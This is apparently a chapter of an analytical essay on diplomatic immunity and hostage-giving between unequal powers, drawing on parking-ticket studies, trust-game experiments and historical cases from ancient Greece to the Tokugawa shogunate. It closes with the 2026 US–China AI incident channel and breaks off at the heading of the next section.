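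Both countries also have independent courts and large diplomatic services of their own. We can't infer from their records how often less orderly governments arrest diplomats, and a government that secretly searches embassies is unlikely to publish how often it does so.

### Parking tickets in New York

Immunity lets diplomats themselves break rules without punishment. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied New York City's records of unpaid parking tickets belonging to diplomats at the United Nations. Until late 2002, the city could ticket a diplomat's car but could not punish anyone who ignored the ticket. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines of over $18 million.

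New York was a good place for the comparison because diplomats from 149 countries faced the same lack of penalties and much the same shortage of parking, with 87 per cent of the missions within a mile of the UN's headquarters. Fisman and Miguel counted only tickets that had gone unpaid for at least 100 days, and adjusted for the size of each country's mission.

| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year before enforcement | After enforcement |
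|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Chad | 125.9 | 0.00 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| China | 9.6 | 0.07 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Before enforcement began, diplomats from 22 countries, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, left almost no parking tickets unpaid. If fear of punishment were the only reason to obey parking rules, they should have broken them as often as other diplomats did.

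#### The link with corruption

Fisman and Miguel compared the tickets with an index of each country's corruption, built from surveys of experts and investors. Diplomats from more corrupt countries left more tickets unpaid. In their model, a country with Norway's level of corruption has about 80 per cent fewer unpaid tickets than one with Nigeria's. The link remained after they controlled for national income, region, officials' pay and the number of cars each mission had. It also appeared in tickets issued late at night and some distance from the UN, when the driver was probably not on official business.

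The simple correlation between corruption and tickets per diplomat was only 0.18, though, so countries differed for many other reasons. Kuwait had the most tickets per diplomat but scored well on the corruption index. A few countries, including Turkey and Oman, received many tickets but paid them all.

The diplomats may also have feared punishment at home. Fisman and Miguel doubt this, because they found only 25 stories on the subject in 504 European news outlets, and diplomats with many early tickets did not leave New York sooner. This makes career damage less likely, although an ambassador could have told staff to behave without anyone outside the mission knowing.

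Some of the more detailed results are less certain. *Cultures of Corruption* (Fisman and Miguel 2006), an earlier version of the study, found that tickets increased most over time among diplomats from more corrupt countries, but in the 2007 version the proportional increase was fastest among those from less corrupt countries. Both versions found that diplomats collected more tickets the longer they stayed, which suggests that they learned what they could get away with. The earlier version also emphasised that diplomats from countries with unfavourable views of the United States collected more tickets, but this result was not consistent in the later analysis.

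The main link with corruption has better support. The 2006 version found a similar pattern among embassy diplomats in London, though the records it used, from 1998 to 2002, were less detailed.

#### What happened when the city could punish

In October 2002 the State Department let New York take away the diplomatic licence plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets. The city took plates from 30 countries as an example to the rest. Unpaid tickets fell by about 98 per cent, from an average of almost 200 a year per country to fewer than four. Fisman and Miguel found that the fall was still well over 90 per cent when they included paid tickets, so diplomats had evidently changed how they parked rather than just starting to pay.

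The penalty worked without breaching anyone's immunity, because New York withdrew something it had given the drivers rather than arresting them or taking them to court. It could do this quickly each time a driver broke the rules. Another new law let the city ask the federal government to deduct the fines, plus 10 per cent, from US aid to the diplomat's country, but the city never used this much heavier threat.

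Diplomats from countries that received US economic aid had roughly half as many unpaid parking tickets as diplomats from otherwise similar countries. Fisman and Miguel suggest goodwill was the reason, but worry about losing the aid would produce the same pattern.

The study measures whether protected guests obey local law, not whether hosts honour immunity, which New York did throughout. It also doesn't show that hosts need a similar penalty, because the city had power over the drivers' plates and no authority has comparable power over a host government. The study is still relevant because it shows that people who face no penalty can behave very differently from one another, and that some will obey a rule anyway.

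A country's diplomats may comply with one local rule but not another. Japan's diplomats had no unpaid parking tickets in New York, yet by September 2025 Japan's embassy in London owed £10.9 million for the congestion charge, a daily fee for driving in the city centre. The US embassy owed the most, £15.9 million, and all missions together owed £164.6 million. Hansard records the British view that the charge resembles a toll, which diplomats must pay. The US embassy considers it a tax, and the Convention exempts diplomats from most taxes. Refusing to pay on these grounds is a legal position, unlike blocking a fire hydrant because nobody can collect the fine.

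### Where states keep embassies

Political scientists have also counted embassies. The Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on states and wars, records which states sent a chargé d'affaires, a minister or an ambassador to which others between 1817 and 2005. (A chargé d'affaires heads a mission without an ambassador's rank.) Researchers can use the data to see whether states that send a mission to another state also receive one from it.

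Many pairs of states exchange embassies, but an embassy is expensive. The Vienna Convention lets a state appoint one ambassador to several countries, so a small state may host an embassy from a country where it has none. In *Distance, Power and Ideology* (2008), Eric Neumayer found that states were more likely to have missions in countries that were nearby or politically similar. Powerful states also sent and received more missions, because they could afford more and other states wanted to be represented in their capitals.

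Missions also vary widely in size. In Fisman and Miguel's data for the UN in 1998, Russia had 86 diplomats, China 69 and Germany 52, while the average country had about 12 and Chad had two. These missions deal with the UN rather than the US government, but staffing at ordinary embassies is also uneven. If a large country keeps 80 diplomats in a small country's capital and receives three in return, each side holds hostages in the theorists' sense. The large country has more people exposed, though the small country might not dare to act against them.

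These uneven exchanges could help test the hostage theory, but a record of where embassies are does not show how hosts treat them. A researcher would also need a list of arrests, searches and other breaches, including those that caused no public quarrel. Even then, countries without an embassy in a particular capital tend to be poorer, more distant and less involved with the host, and any of these differences might affect how the two governments behave.

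#### Embassies and conflict

If countries with embassies in each other's capitals fight less, the embassies may be helping, because governments that talk regularly may clear up misunderstandings before they become dangerous. But the friendship may also have come first, which researchers call reverse causation. Governments open embassies where they expect to cooperate, and they often recall an ambassador when a dispute is getting worse. An ambassador's absence could therefore predict a conflict without contributing to it.

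In *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (2021), Matt Malis partly separated the effects of ambassador turnover from those of worsening relations. US ambassadors usually rotate after about three years, so many leave on schedule rather than because relations have deteriorated. Malis used this schedule to compare periods of turnover with other periods. Turnover reduced US exports to the host country and raised the risk of a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of military force.

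This is better evidence that diplomats are useful than a simple comparison of friendly and hostile countries. It supports the idea that a host loses something when it damages its diplomatic channel. But the study covers American ambassadors, whose government is unusually powerful, and the rest of the embassy stays open when one leaves. It can't show what a host would lose by expelling everyone, or whether a much stronger host would mind.

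### Hostages in the laboratory

Experiments can avoid reverse causation because the researcher decides who gets the chance to make a commitment. Several have tested whether people cooperate more when one of them can put up a hostage, usually money or points that the owner loses by cheating.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) explains the idea with a trust game, in which a first player must decide whether to rely on a second. Suppose that both get 10 points if the first player refuses. If the first player trusts the second and the second honors that trust, both get 20. If the second player cheats, the first gets nothing and the second gets 30. A selfish second player would cheat to gain the extra 10 points. The first player expects this and refuses, so both end up with 10.

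Now suppose the second player puts up a hostage at the start and loses it only after cheating. If the hostage is worth more than 10 points to the second player, that player no longer gains by cheating. The first player can safely trust, and both get 20. The second player gains from giving the hostage even though nobody required it.

The calculation changes if an honest player can lose the hostage by accident. If the chance of this is 25 per cent, an honest player who offers a hostage worth K loses 0.25K on average, while a cheat loses all of K. Honesty is at least as good as cheating if 20 − 0.25K is at least 30 − K, so K must be at least 13.3. But the player won't offer the hostage unless 20 − 0.25K is more than the 10 points available without trust, so K must also be less than 40. The points are invented, but in Raub's fuller model, too, a hostage can be too valuable to offer or worth too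 little to deter cheating.

Governments face similar accidents, since a country whose diplomats are attacked by a mob may retaliate even if the host government tried to stop the attack. A government that expects such retaliation may be unwilling to keep many people or assets within that country's reach.

A hostage can also provide information. Raub gives the example of an employee who buys a house near a new job. The purchase makes more sense for someone who plans to stay than for someone who expects a better offer elsewhere, so it helps the employer tell them apart. Similarly, a government that plans to raid another country's embassy has a reason to bring its own diplomats home from that country first, so keeping them there is some evidence that it plans no raid.

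#### What the experiments found

*Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993) used several prisoner's dilemma experiments to test a model of when hostages should produce cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, unlike in the trust game, both players can cheat. A companion study, *Hostages as a commitment device* (Raub and Keren, 1993), tested the theory in a set of scenarios.

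Raub reviews this work and later trust-game experiments, and reports that hostages strongly affected trust and cooperation when the cheated party received the hostage as compensation. His theory predicts that compensation matters most when things can go wrong even if nobody cheats.

This result seems to conflict with Williamson's advice to choose a hostage that the holder has little reason to keep. But in Raub's model, the holder receives the hostage only under conditions fixed in advance, so compensation reassures the holder without tempting them to steal. Two governments would first need a way to stop the holder from keeping the hostage when those conditions haven't been met.

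People may also respond to the gesture itself. Raub notes that a player might see the offer of a hostage as kind and want to return the kindness, or take offence when the other player could have offered one and didn't. A hostage too small to deter cheating could then still increase cooperation. Danese and Mittone (2022), in *Pledging one's trustworthiness through gifts*, studied gifts in a trust game where the second player could send a token before the first decided whether to transfer money. Some pairs played together repeatedly, while other players changed partners each round. Players often sent tokens. The sender loses a gift whether or not they later cheat, so it cannot deter cheating in the way a hostage can.

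#### How far players resemble states

The experiments support one part of the hostage theory quite well. People can understand that limiting their own options may make others trust them, and a suitable hostage can help. But the typical player is a student who has a few pounds or dollars at stake, knows the payoffs and decides alone. A government may not know what the other side values, and its leaders can let diplomats or taxpayers bear the losses.

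A larger difference is that the laboratory has an enforcer, the experimenter, who makes sure that a cheat loses the hostage and an honest player gets it back. In diplomacy nobody does this, and the holder can seize the hostage without cause. Raub openly treats the rules for handling hostages as given, which is reasonable for studying contracts but leaves out much of the problem when there is no enforcer.

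Only the second player in the trust game can cheat, an inequality somewhat like that between a strong host and a weak sending state. But the first, weaker player can refuse to take part and still keep 10 points, and the stronger player cannot threaten to take them. A closer test would let the stronger player impose large losses on the weaker one, make the weaker player lose points by retaliating, and let the players themselves decide whether to return or seize the hostages.

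## Dealings between unequal powers: envoys, hostages and one-sided privileges

Experimenters can't give one player the power to destroy another, but many rulers could have destroyed the governments that sent them envoys. If fear of retaliation were the only thing protecting envoys, envoys from weak states should have fared much worse than envoys from strong ones. To check this, we need to know whose people were at risk in each case, who could retaliate, and what restrained the stronger side.

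### Killing a stronger ruler's envoys

The Spartans killed heralds sent by Darius, who ruled the largest empire of their day. Sparta later sent two volunteers, Sperthias and Bulis, to his son Xerxes to die in atonement. Sparta could not have punished Xerxes for executing them. According to Herodotus, he spared them because he refused to copy Sparta's crime and would not free Sparta from its guilt by taking two lives in exchange.

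This second reason makes Xerxes's restraint look less like pure honour, since he was about to invade Greece and sparing the men left Sparta in the wrong. He also had little to gain from killing them. Herodotus wrote decades later and could hardly have known the king's exact words. He also reports that Xerxes, despite his power to retaliate on a huge scale, sent no heralds to Sparta or Athens when he demanded submission from the other Greek cities, because both had killed his father's heralds.

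In 430 BC, sons of the two volunteers were travelling to Asia as Spartan ambassadors when a Thracian king betrayed them to the Athenians, who executed them. According to the Greek historian Thucydides, the Athenians said they were repaying Sparta for killing merchants it had captured at sea. Athens and Sparta were at war and fairly evenly matched, so each could retaliate against the other. Reciprocity led to the sons' deaths, whereas a far stronger king had spared their fathers.

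#### The Mongols and Khwarezm

In 1218 the governor of Otrar, a trading city in what is now Kazakhstan, killed about 450 merchants in a caravan from Genghis Khan's Mongol empire. Otrar belonged to Khwarezm, an empire that covered much of Central Asia and Iran. The governor accused the merchants of spying. He may have been partly right, since both empires used merchants as spies, but he also took their goods.

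Accounts differ on how many official envoys died. *Indian Antiquary Vol 13* cites a Mongol chronicle that mentions one envoy and about a hundred dead, and an account of the travels of Genghis Khan's adviser Yelü Chucai that mentions several envoys and several hundred merchants. Genghis Khan then sent three more envoys to demand redress from Khwarezm's ruler, Shah Muhammad II. The shah killed one and sent the other two home with their beards shaved off.

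The Mongols invaded in 1219, captured Otrar the following February and executed its governor. They had destroyed the empire by 1221. *Otrar* (Schwarz, 1998) argues that the killings changed the direction of Mongol expansion. *Today in Central Asian history*, from the newsletter Foreign Exchanges, doubts that Genghis Khan was looking for an excuse to invade, because he was still fighting in northern China and seems not to have prepared for a war in the west.

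Muhammad probably didn't think he was provoking a stronger power. Chroniclers credited him with more than 400,000 soldiers, surely too many, while recent estimates of the invading army range from 50,000 to 75,000. He expected the nomads to fail at Otrar's walls. A threat of retaliation can't deter a host that badly underestimates it, and here it became clear which side was stronger only once they were at war.

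The destruction of Khwarezm did not make Mongol envoys safe elsewhere. Princes of Rus killed some in 1223, shortly before the Mongols defeated them at the Kalka River. Egypt's sultan killed others in 1260 and then defeated a Mongol army. Japan's rulers beheaded Mongol envoys in 1275 and 1279 and survived the invasion of 1281. The envoys to Egypt and Japan had come to demand submission, so they were of little use to a ruler who had already decided to fight.

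#### Macau's embassy to Japan

Japan faced no such danger in 1640, when the Portuguese city of Macau sent an unarmed embassy to ask for trade to reopen. The Tokugawa shogunate, Japan's military government, had banned Portuguese ships the year before because it associated them with Christian missionaries. The shogunate's officials beheaded 61 members of the embassy and spared 13 to take the news home.

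Macau could not retaliate, and Portugal was too far away and too weak to do so on its behalf. Japan also no longer needed Portuguese merchants, since Dutch and Chinese ships could bring the same goods. This is very close to the theory's worst case for an envoy.

### One-way embassies in Istanbul

The Ottoman Empire hosted resident European envoys for more than three centuries before it opened a permanent embassy of its own. Venice had a resident envoy in Istanbul from 1454, the year after the Ottomans conquered the city. France sent one in 1535 and England in 1583. The sultans sent envoys abroad for single missions, but their first permanent embassy, in London, opened in 1793.

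In peacetime the Ottomans usually left resident European envoys alone, even though no Ottoman ambassador abroad was at risk of retaliation. One reason was Islamic law, which protected foreign envoys through *amān*, a grant of safety that covered their person and property. They also had practical reasons. European merchants paid customs duties, and France was a useful ally against the Habsburgs.

This protection often ended when war began. When the Ottomans attacked Venetian Cyprus in 1570, they confined Venice's resident envoy, Marcantonio Barbaro, to his house. When they went to war with Russia in 1768, they locked its resident envoy, Aleksei Obreskov, in the Seven Towers fortress, and in 1787 they imprisoned another Russian envoy there.

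The theory predicts such treatment at the outbreak of war, but the Ottomans still found some of their prisoners useful. Barbaro stayed in touch with the grand vizier through his doctor and negotiated the peace of 1573 without leaving Istanbul. A host can apparently imprison an ambassador and still negotiate through him, at least when his government needs peace badly enough.

The European governments did have some ways to respond. In 1570 Venice detained Ottoman merchants, and the two sides discussed exchanging them for Venetian merchants in Ottoman hands. Russia refused to discuss peace until the Ottomans freed Obreskov, which they did in 1771. By then Russia had destroyed their fleet and was winning on land.

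The new Ottoman embassies soon provided a rough test of the hostage theory. When Napoleon invaded Ottoman Egypt in 1798, the Ottomans imprisoned the French chargé d'affaires, Pierre Ruffin. The risk that France would imprison their ambassador in Paris, Seyyid Ali Efendi, in return did not stop them. France did not imprison him, and in 1801 he negotiated preliminary peace terms with the French foreign minister.

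The Ottomans let the Russian envoy leave when war broke out in 1806, and the custom of imprisoning envoys died out soon afterwards. By then the empire was weaker than its main European rivals and knew more about their diplomatic customs, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to reciprocity.

### Resident ministers imposed on China

In China, the stronger states sent the resident envoys and used force to make the host accept them. The Qing court had long received foreign envoys as bearers of tribute, and it did not want them living in Beijing. Britain and France gained the right to station envoys there in treaties of 1858, during a war. When the court resisted, they returned with a larger army in 1860.

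That September, Qing forces seized almost 40 British, French and Indian members of a party travelling under a flag of truce. They included Harry Parkes, one of the British negotiators. The court regarded Parkes as a mastermind of the invasion and seems to have hoped that capturing him would stop the army's advance. Instead the army marched on Beijing, and about half the prisoners died from ill-treatment.

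In revenge, Lord Elgin, the British envoy, had his troops burn the Summer Palace, a huge complex of halls and gardens outside Beijing that French and British soldiers had already looted. He chose this over a larger fine because he wanted to punish the emperor personally and thought a fine would fall on the emperor's subjects. The French refused to join in the burning. Within a week China had accepted the allies' terms, and British and French ministers moved to Beijing in 1861.

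Britain had diplomats within China's reach for sixteen years before China sent a resident minister to London in 1877. In a simple hostage model, this should have given China leverage, but China had learned shortly before those years that Britain would retaliate if it harmed British diplomats.

#### The siege of the legations

In 1900, the memory of 1860 did not protect the foreign legations (ministers' missions). In June an anti-foreign movement, the Boxers, entered Beijing, and foreign navies captured the forts guarding the route to the capital. The court ordered the foreign ministers to leave within 24 hours. On 20 June a Qing soldier shot and killed the German minister, Clemens von Ketteler, in the street. Boxers and imperial troops then besieged the legations for 55 days, with about 900 foreigners and 3,000 Chinese Christians inside.

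The attack on the forts had put the diplomats in more danger, so their vulnerability did little to restrain their own governments. The attack may also have convinced the Qing court that it was already at war and had little left to lose. A determined assault would probably have succeeded, but the court was divided. Ronglu, a senior commander, appears to have withheld his heaviest guns, and the attackers observed a truce for part of July.

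China's ministers abroad remained safe. Wu Tingfang, China's minister in Washington, got a coded telegram to the American minister in Beijing and passed back the minister's reply, from which the US government learned that the legations were still holding out. If the United States had locked Wu up in retaliation, it would have lost one of the few people who could get a message through.

An army from eight countries relieved the legations in August 1900. In the Boxer Protocol of September 1901, China agreed to pay 450 million taels of silver over 39 years, punish officials who had supported the Boxers, some of them with death, and send a prince to Berlin to apologise. The protocol also allowed foreign troops to guard an enlarged legation quarter, where Chinese people could not live, and to hold points along the route to the sea.

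These guards greatly reduced China's ability to harm foreign diplomats, so the stronger states could keep their embassies in Beijing without leaving hostages there. Their power still had limits. The allies left the dynasty in place when they could have divided up the country, partly because each feared what the others would take.

### From immunity to foreign courts

Western governments also obtained protection for their merchants and sailors in Asia through consular jurisdiction, under which a foreigner accused of a crime appeared before his own country's consul instead of a local judge. In *The (Almost) Fall of the Legal Fiction of Extraterritoriality*, Yoon (2026) describes how lawyers helped justify these courts by stretching the fiction that an ambassador is outside the host's territory.

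The Ottomans had granted such privileges while they were still strong. From the sixteenth century, these grants, called capitulations, let French consuls judge cases between French nationals. This attracted trade and spared Ottoman officials from settling foreigners' quarrels. The capitulations of 1740 confirmed that French ambassadors and consuls would try serious crimes by French citizens. As the balance of power changed, later sultans could no longer withdraw these privileges.

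China and Japan accepted consular courts from a position of weakness. China agreed to them in 1843, after Britain had defeated it in the First Opium War, and Japan agreed in an 1858 treaty with the United States, a few years after American warships had forced it to open its ports. British merchants in Shanghai were subject to British courts, but Chinese merchants in London had no equivalent exemption from English courts.

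Unlike diplomatic immunity, which is reciprocal and covers a limited number of officials, consular jurisdiction was one-sided and covered every national of the foreign state, including those who came to trade or look for work. A local person with a complaint against any of them had to take it to a foreign court.

Treaties between China and Japan show how much power determined which country held the privilege. In a treaty of 1871, when neither dominated the other, each let the other's consuls try their own nationals. Japan defeated China in the war of 1894–95, and under a new treaty in 1896 Japan kept its consular courts in China while China lost its own in Japan.

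#### A tool of empire?

Historians traditionally saw extraterritoriality as a tool of empire. As Yoon summarizes this view, nineteenth-century lawyers held that only sovereign states could make real law and assumed that non-Western societies could not be fully sovereign, so they concluded Westerners should not have to obey those societies' courts.

More recent historians give a more complicated account. Richard Chang examined more than 3,500 cases between foreigners and Japanese people in nineteenth-century Japan and judged fewer than one per cent of the outcomes unfair. In the Ottoman Empire, non-Muslims often chose Islamic courts when they expected a better result there. Eileen Scully's research on China shows that the US government also used extraterritoriality to discipline its own citizens, many of whom wanted US protection without paying US taxes.

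These findings weaken the charge that consular courts were usually corrupt or biased, but not the complaint that the host had lost authority over people living on its soil. Even when the foreign judges were fair, the host had not appointed them and could not remove them.

The system could also leave gaps. In 1883 a court in Aix-en-Provence tried a French resident of Cairo who had forged Egyptian money. Egypt's courts had no authority over him, and the relevant French law punished people who counterfeited foreign money in France. The court applied it anyway by treating his crime as if it had happened on French soil. French jurists criticised the ruling, and one of them, Eugène Delepoulle, thought the man might otherwise have gone free.

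By then many European lawyers had turned against the fiction. The Belgian jurist François Laurent called it "the most absurd invention of legal experts". He and his Italian followers wanted fewer privileges of every kind, partly because they were fighting the Catholic Church's claims to be above state law. They accepted consular courts only where a treaty allowed them. Others, such as François Piétri, also rejected the fiction but still defended the courts on the grounds of treaties and practical need.

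Asian jurists used the European criticisms against the European consular courts. In 1890 Ishikawa Kin'ichirō, a Tokyo judge, argued that consular jurisdiction undermined sovereignty and let foreigners escape punishment. Japan got rid of the courts in 1899, after adopting Western-style legal codes and winning a major war. China could make the same arguments, but Britain and the United States kept their courts there until 1943, when they needed China as an ally against Japan. The legal arguments seem to have helped mainly states that already had other bargaining power.

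### Treaty hostages and the direction in which they passed

Sending people to work in an embassy also puts them where the host could harm them. Medieval rulers handed over hostages specifically so that the holder could harm them if a promise was broken. According to *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (Kosto 2012), people often broke these promises, but holders rarely executed the hostages.

Scholars disagree about whether hostages usually passed in one direction. Olsson (2019), in *Hostages of the Northmen*, writes that one-sided giving happened mainly after a defeat and that exchanges were far more common. *Attalus and Leo Escape from the Franks*, on the teaching website Medieval Slavery, calls exchanges "relatively unusual". They may differ because they cover different kinds of agreement. Olsson describes truces, in which two armies each needed a guarantee for a short time, while the website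 covers alliances, surrenders and promises of loyalty, which could last for years.

In lasting relationships, hostages tended to pass from the weak to the strong. Lavelle notes in *Perceiving and Personifying Status and Submission in Pre-Viking England* that under early Irish law, a ruler's status depended partly on the hostages he held. He also cites Kosto's finding that the Franks, who had mostly received hostages, began giving them to the Vikings after 840. The same people changed roles when their position worsened, which is good evidence that power determined who gave hostages.

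Holding hostages also let a ruler advertise his power. In 1209 William I of Scotland handed over his daughters Margaret and Isabella to King John of England under the Treaty of Norham. John displayed them at his court, which *The State of Play* (Bennett and Weikert, 2016) interprets as a sign of his dominance over the Scottish king. A stronger ruler could also use hostages to change the society they came from. *The Lives of Hostages and Their Influence on the Conversion and Acculturation* (Kaljusaar) argues that the hostages whom crusaders demanded from Baltic elites in the thirteenth century helped spread Christianity and European customs in their homelands.

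#### Whom the hostages bound

*Aitire, 人質, тали, όμηρος, رهن, obses* (Hicklin 2019) describes hostages as binding the giver to terms the recipient sets. So when only one side gives hostages, the other has put up nothing to guarantee its own promises.

In 655 the Mercian king Penda marched against King Oswiu of Northumbria with a much larger army, while Penda's queen held Oswiu's son Ecgfrith hostage. As far as we know, the Northumbrians held no son of Penda's, so he did not risk losing one by attacking. But holding Ecgfrith did not make Oswiu submit. Oswiu fought and won, and Penda died in the battle. Ecgfrith survived and later became king.

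Some holders did harm their hostages. Cnut, the future king of England, mutilated English hostages in 1014 after their people abandoned him for a rival. King John hanged 28 Welsh hostages in 1212 because of a revolt in Wales. He also held two sons of William Marshal, whom King Stephen had spared when Marshal was a boy. The History Jar's *medieval hostages* (2022) suggests that this might be why the elder son later joined a rebellion against John.

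The Welsh and the Scots could not force John to make concessions over the hostages, but his own barons did. In Magna Carta, the charter they imposed on him in 1215, he promised to return the hostages he had taken from the English and the Welsh, and to deal with the Scottish king's claim for his sisters and hostages. The pope annulled the charter within three months. The sisters, Margaret and Isabella, never went home for good, and both later married English noblemen.

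Even an exchange could fail if the rulers gave hostages they didn't care about. In about 530 the Frankish kings Theoderic and Childebert swore not to attack each other and exchanged hostages, many of them sons of Roman senatorial families. Those families had a great deal to lose if the peace broke down, but the kings decided whether to keep it. When the kings fell out, the hostages' guardians enslaved them. One hostage, Attalus, looked after horses near Trier until his uncle's cook got himself sold into the same household and helped him escape.

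### The lords' families in Edo

The Tokugawa shoguns made hostage-taking a permanent part of government. Japan had about 260 regional lords, or daimyo, who governed their own domains and kept their own soldiers. In 1635 the shogunate formalised a rule requiring lords to spend every other year in the shogun's city of Edo, now Tokyo, and it soon extended the rule to nearly all of them. Their wives and heirs had to live there all the time. Guards on the highways checked for guns being brought into Edo and for women leaving the city.

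No lord mounted a serious challenge to the shogunate for more than two centuries, partly because the system was so expensive. A lord had to keep a large household in Edo as well as one at home, and travel between them with hundreds or thousands of retainers, which left him less to spend on war. The heirs also grew up together in Edo and may have come to feel at home there, so it's hard to say how much the threat to the families mattered.

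The shogun gave the lords no hostages in return. In the early decades he often confiscated domains or moved lords to new ones. But he depended on the lords to govern most of the country, and pushing too many of them at once might have united them against him. This gave them some protection even without an exchange of hostages.

In 1862 the shogunate was short of money and under pressure from foreign governments and its own lords. It cut the time that lords had to spend in Edo and let their families go home. A coalition of western domains overthrew it less than six years later. Releasing the hostages may have made rebellion easier, but a secure shogunate would not have released them, so its weakness probably explains both the release and the overthrow.

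### When the stronger side gave hostages

Tokugawa Ieyasu, who founded the Tokugawa shogunate, had himself received a hostage from a stronger man. In 1586 Toyotomi Hideyoshi controlled much more of Japan than Ieyasu did, but his earlier campaign against Ieyasu had gone badly. Hideyoshi wanted Ieyasu to come to Osaka and submit in person, and Ieyasu had good reason to fear a trap. Hideyoshi married his sister to Ieyasu, then sent his own mother to stay in Ieyasu's territory. Ieyasu came, submitted and went home safely, and Hideyoshi got his mother back.

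Hideyoshi could perhaps have forced Ieyasu to submit, but a war would have been expensive and he had other enemies. Giving a hostage was a smaller sacrifice, especially since she had to stay for only a few weeks and he knew he meant to keep his promise.

Frankish nobles had done something similar in 936, when they wanted the exiled prince Louis to return from England as their king. His mother Eadgifu, who had taken refuge in England, had little power in Francia, but the nobles could not make Louis king without her cooperation. According to *Eadgifu, Louis IV, and Female Power* (University of St Andrews, 2019), they therefore gave her hostages for his safe passage, the only surviving example from the early Middle Ages of a continental kingdom giving hostages to someone in Britain.

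The higher-ranking party could also be the weaker one. In 720 BC the king of Zhou, the nominal overlord of the Chinese states, exchanged sons as hostages with his subject, the duke of Zheng, because he could no longer control the duke. Feng's *Chronicles of the Eastern Zhou Kingdoms* (translated 2023), a seventeenth-century historical novel, has a chapter named after the exchange. The arrangement did not last long. After the king died, Zheng's troops carried off the royal grain, and an ancient Chinese commentary on the affair concludes that hostages are useless without sincerity.

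The claim that hostages pass from weak to strong is mostly right for conquests and lasting submission, but it fails when the stronger side wants something it can't easily take by force. Hideyoshi needed Ieyasu to travel, and the Frankish nobles needed Eadgifu to let her son go. In both cases the weaker party could refuse, and the stronger one needed its trust only briefly. It is much harder to find a powerful ruler who left valuable hostages with a weak one for years without an army ready to avenge them.

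### Restraint without fear of retaliation

A strong government may have reasons to respect a weak state's embassy even if it has given no hostages and fears no reprisal. US forces treated two diplomatic missions very differently when they invaded Panama in December 1989 to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega.

On 29 December American soldiers searched the Nicaraguan ambassador's residence and found weapons there. Nicaragua could not have threatened the United States militarily, but it expelled 20 of the American diplomats in its capital. Thirteen of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for a resolution about the search, but the United States vetoed it. A weak state could evidently retaliate lawfully, and other governments were willing to support it. None of this hurt the United States very much, though President George H. W. Bush admitted that the search had been a mistake.

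Noriega had taken refuge in the Vatican's embassy on 24 December. The Americans had come to capture him and could have done so in minutes. They surrounded the building and played loud rock music at it, but stayed outside until he surrendered on 3 January, after the pope's envoy persuaded him to leave.

The Vatican could not retaliate with force and had no other obvious way to hurt the United States directly. But storming the Vatican's embassy would have outraged Catholics in the United States and Latin America and made it harder for Washington to complain the next time someone overran an American embassy. Waiting also carried little risk because Noriega had nowhere to go. We don't know what the soldiers would have done if he had been about to escape.

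Domestic courts can restrain a strong host too. In the early 1990s Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, fell far behind on the rent for its UN mission in New York, and the landlord asked a court to evict the mission. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that the landlord could claim the money but could not have the mission removed, because the premises were inviolable. The US government had sided with Zaire, presumably to protect its own embassies.

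Zaire was poor, badly governed and losing its value to Washington after the Cold War. It still received the same protection as a major power, because the judges applied the same treaty to everyone. But Congress could have taken that protection away, since under American law a later statute can override a treaty, and Zaire could have done little to prevent it.

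## Channels of communication between unequal AI powers

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for artificial intelligence (AI), so that either government could warn or question the other about a dangerous event. Neither country could easily crush the other. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, describing them as "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". But if one later pulled far ahead, they would start with whatever channel they had already built.

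### The US–China incident channel

Bessent proposed the channel to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Bessent wanted a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out US controls on chip exports, one of the main disputes between the two countries.

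Donald Trump and Xi Jinping approved the idea in Washington later that week. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council published almost the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue's next session would take place "by" November, while the State Council said "in" November.

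Neither sentence specifies who would operate the channel, what would count as an incident or how quickly the other side must reply. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, immediately noted that "incident" was undefined. On 11 November the Treasury released remarks in which Bessent promised prompt notice of serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing models before release. He gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

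The gaps remained a week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China had no shared criteria for notifying each other and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical fault for an attack.

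Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Afterwards, Bessent emphasised a result about weapons rather than the channel. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second promise differs from the first because it does not cover smaller operations. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

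So by late November the two governments had agreed to a channel but had not published any rules for using it. Lonergan points out that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of AI power. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that rivals take to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely.

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on applying such measures to AI. Its proceedings list six, including crisis hotlines, the sharing of information about incidents, joint exercises, and published descriptions of what a model can do. The participants also noted that private companies, not governments, developed most AI systems, a difficulty Cold War diplomats had not faced.

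### Hotlines, answered and unanswered

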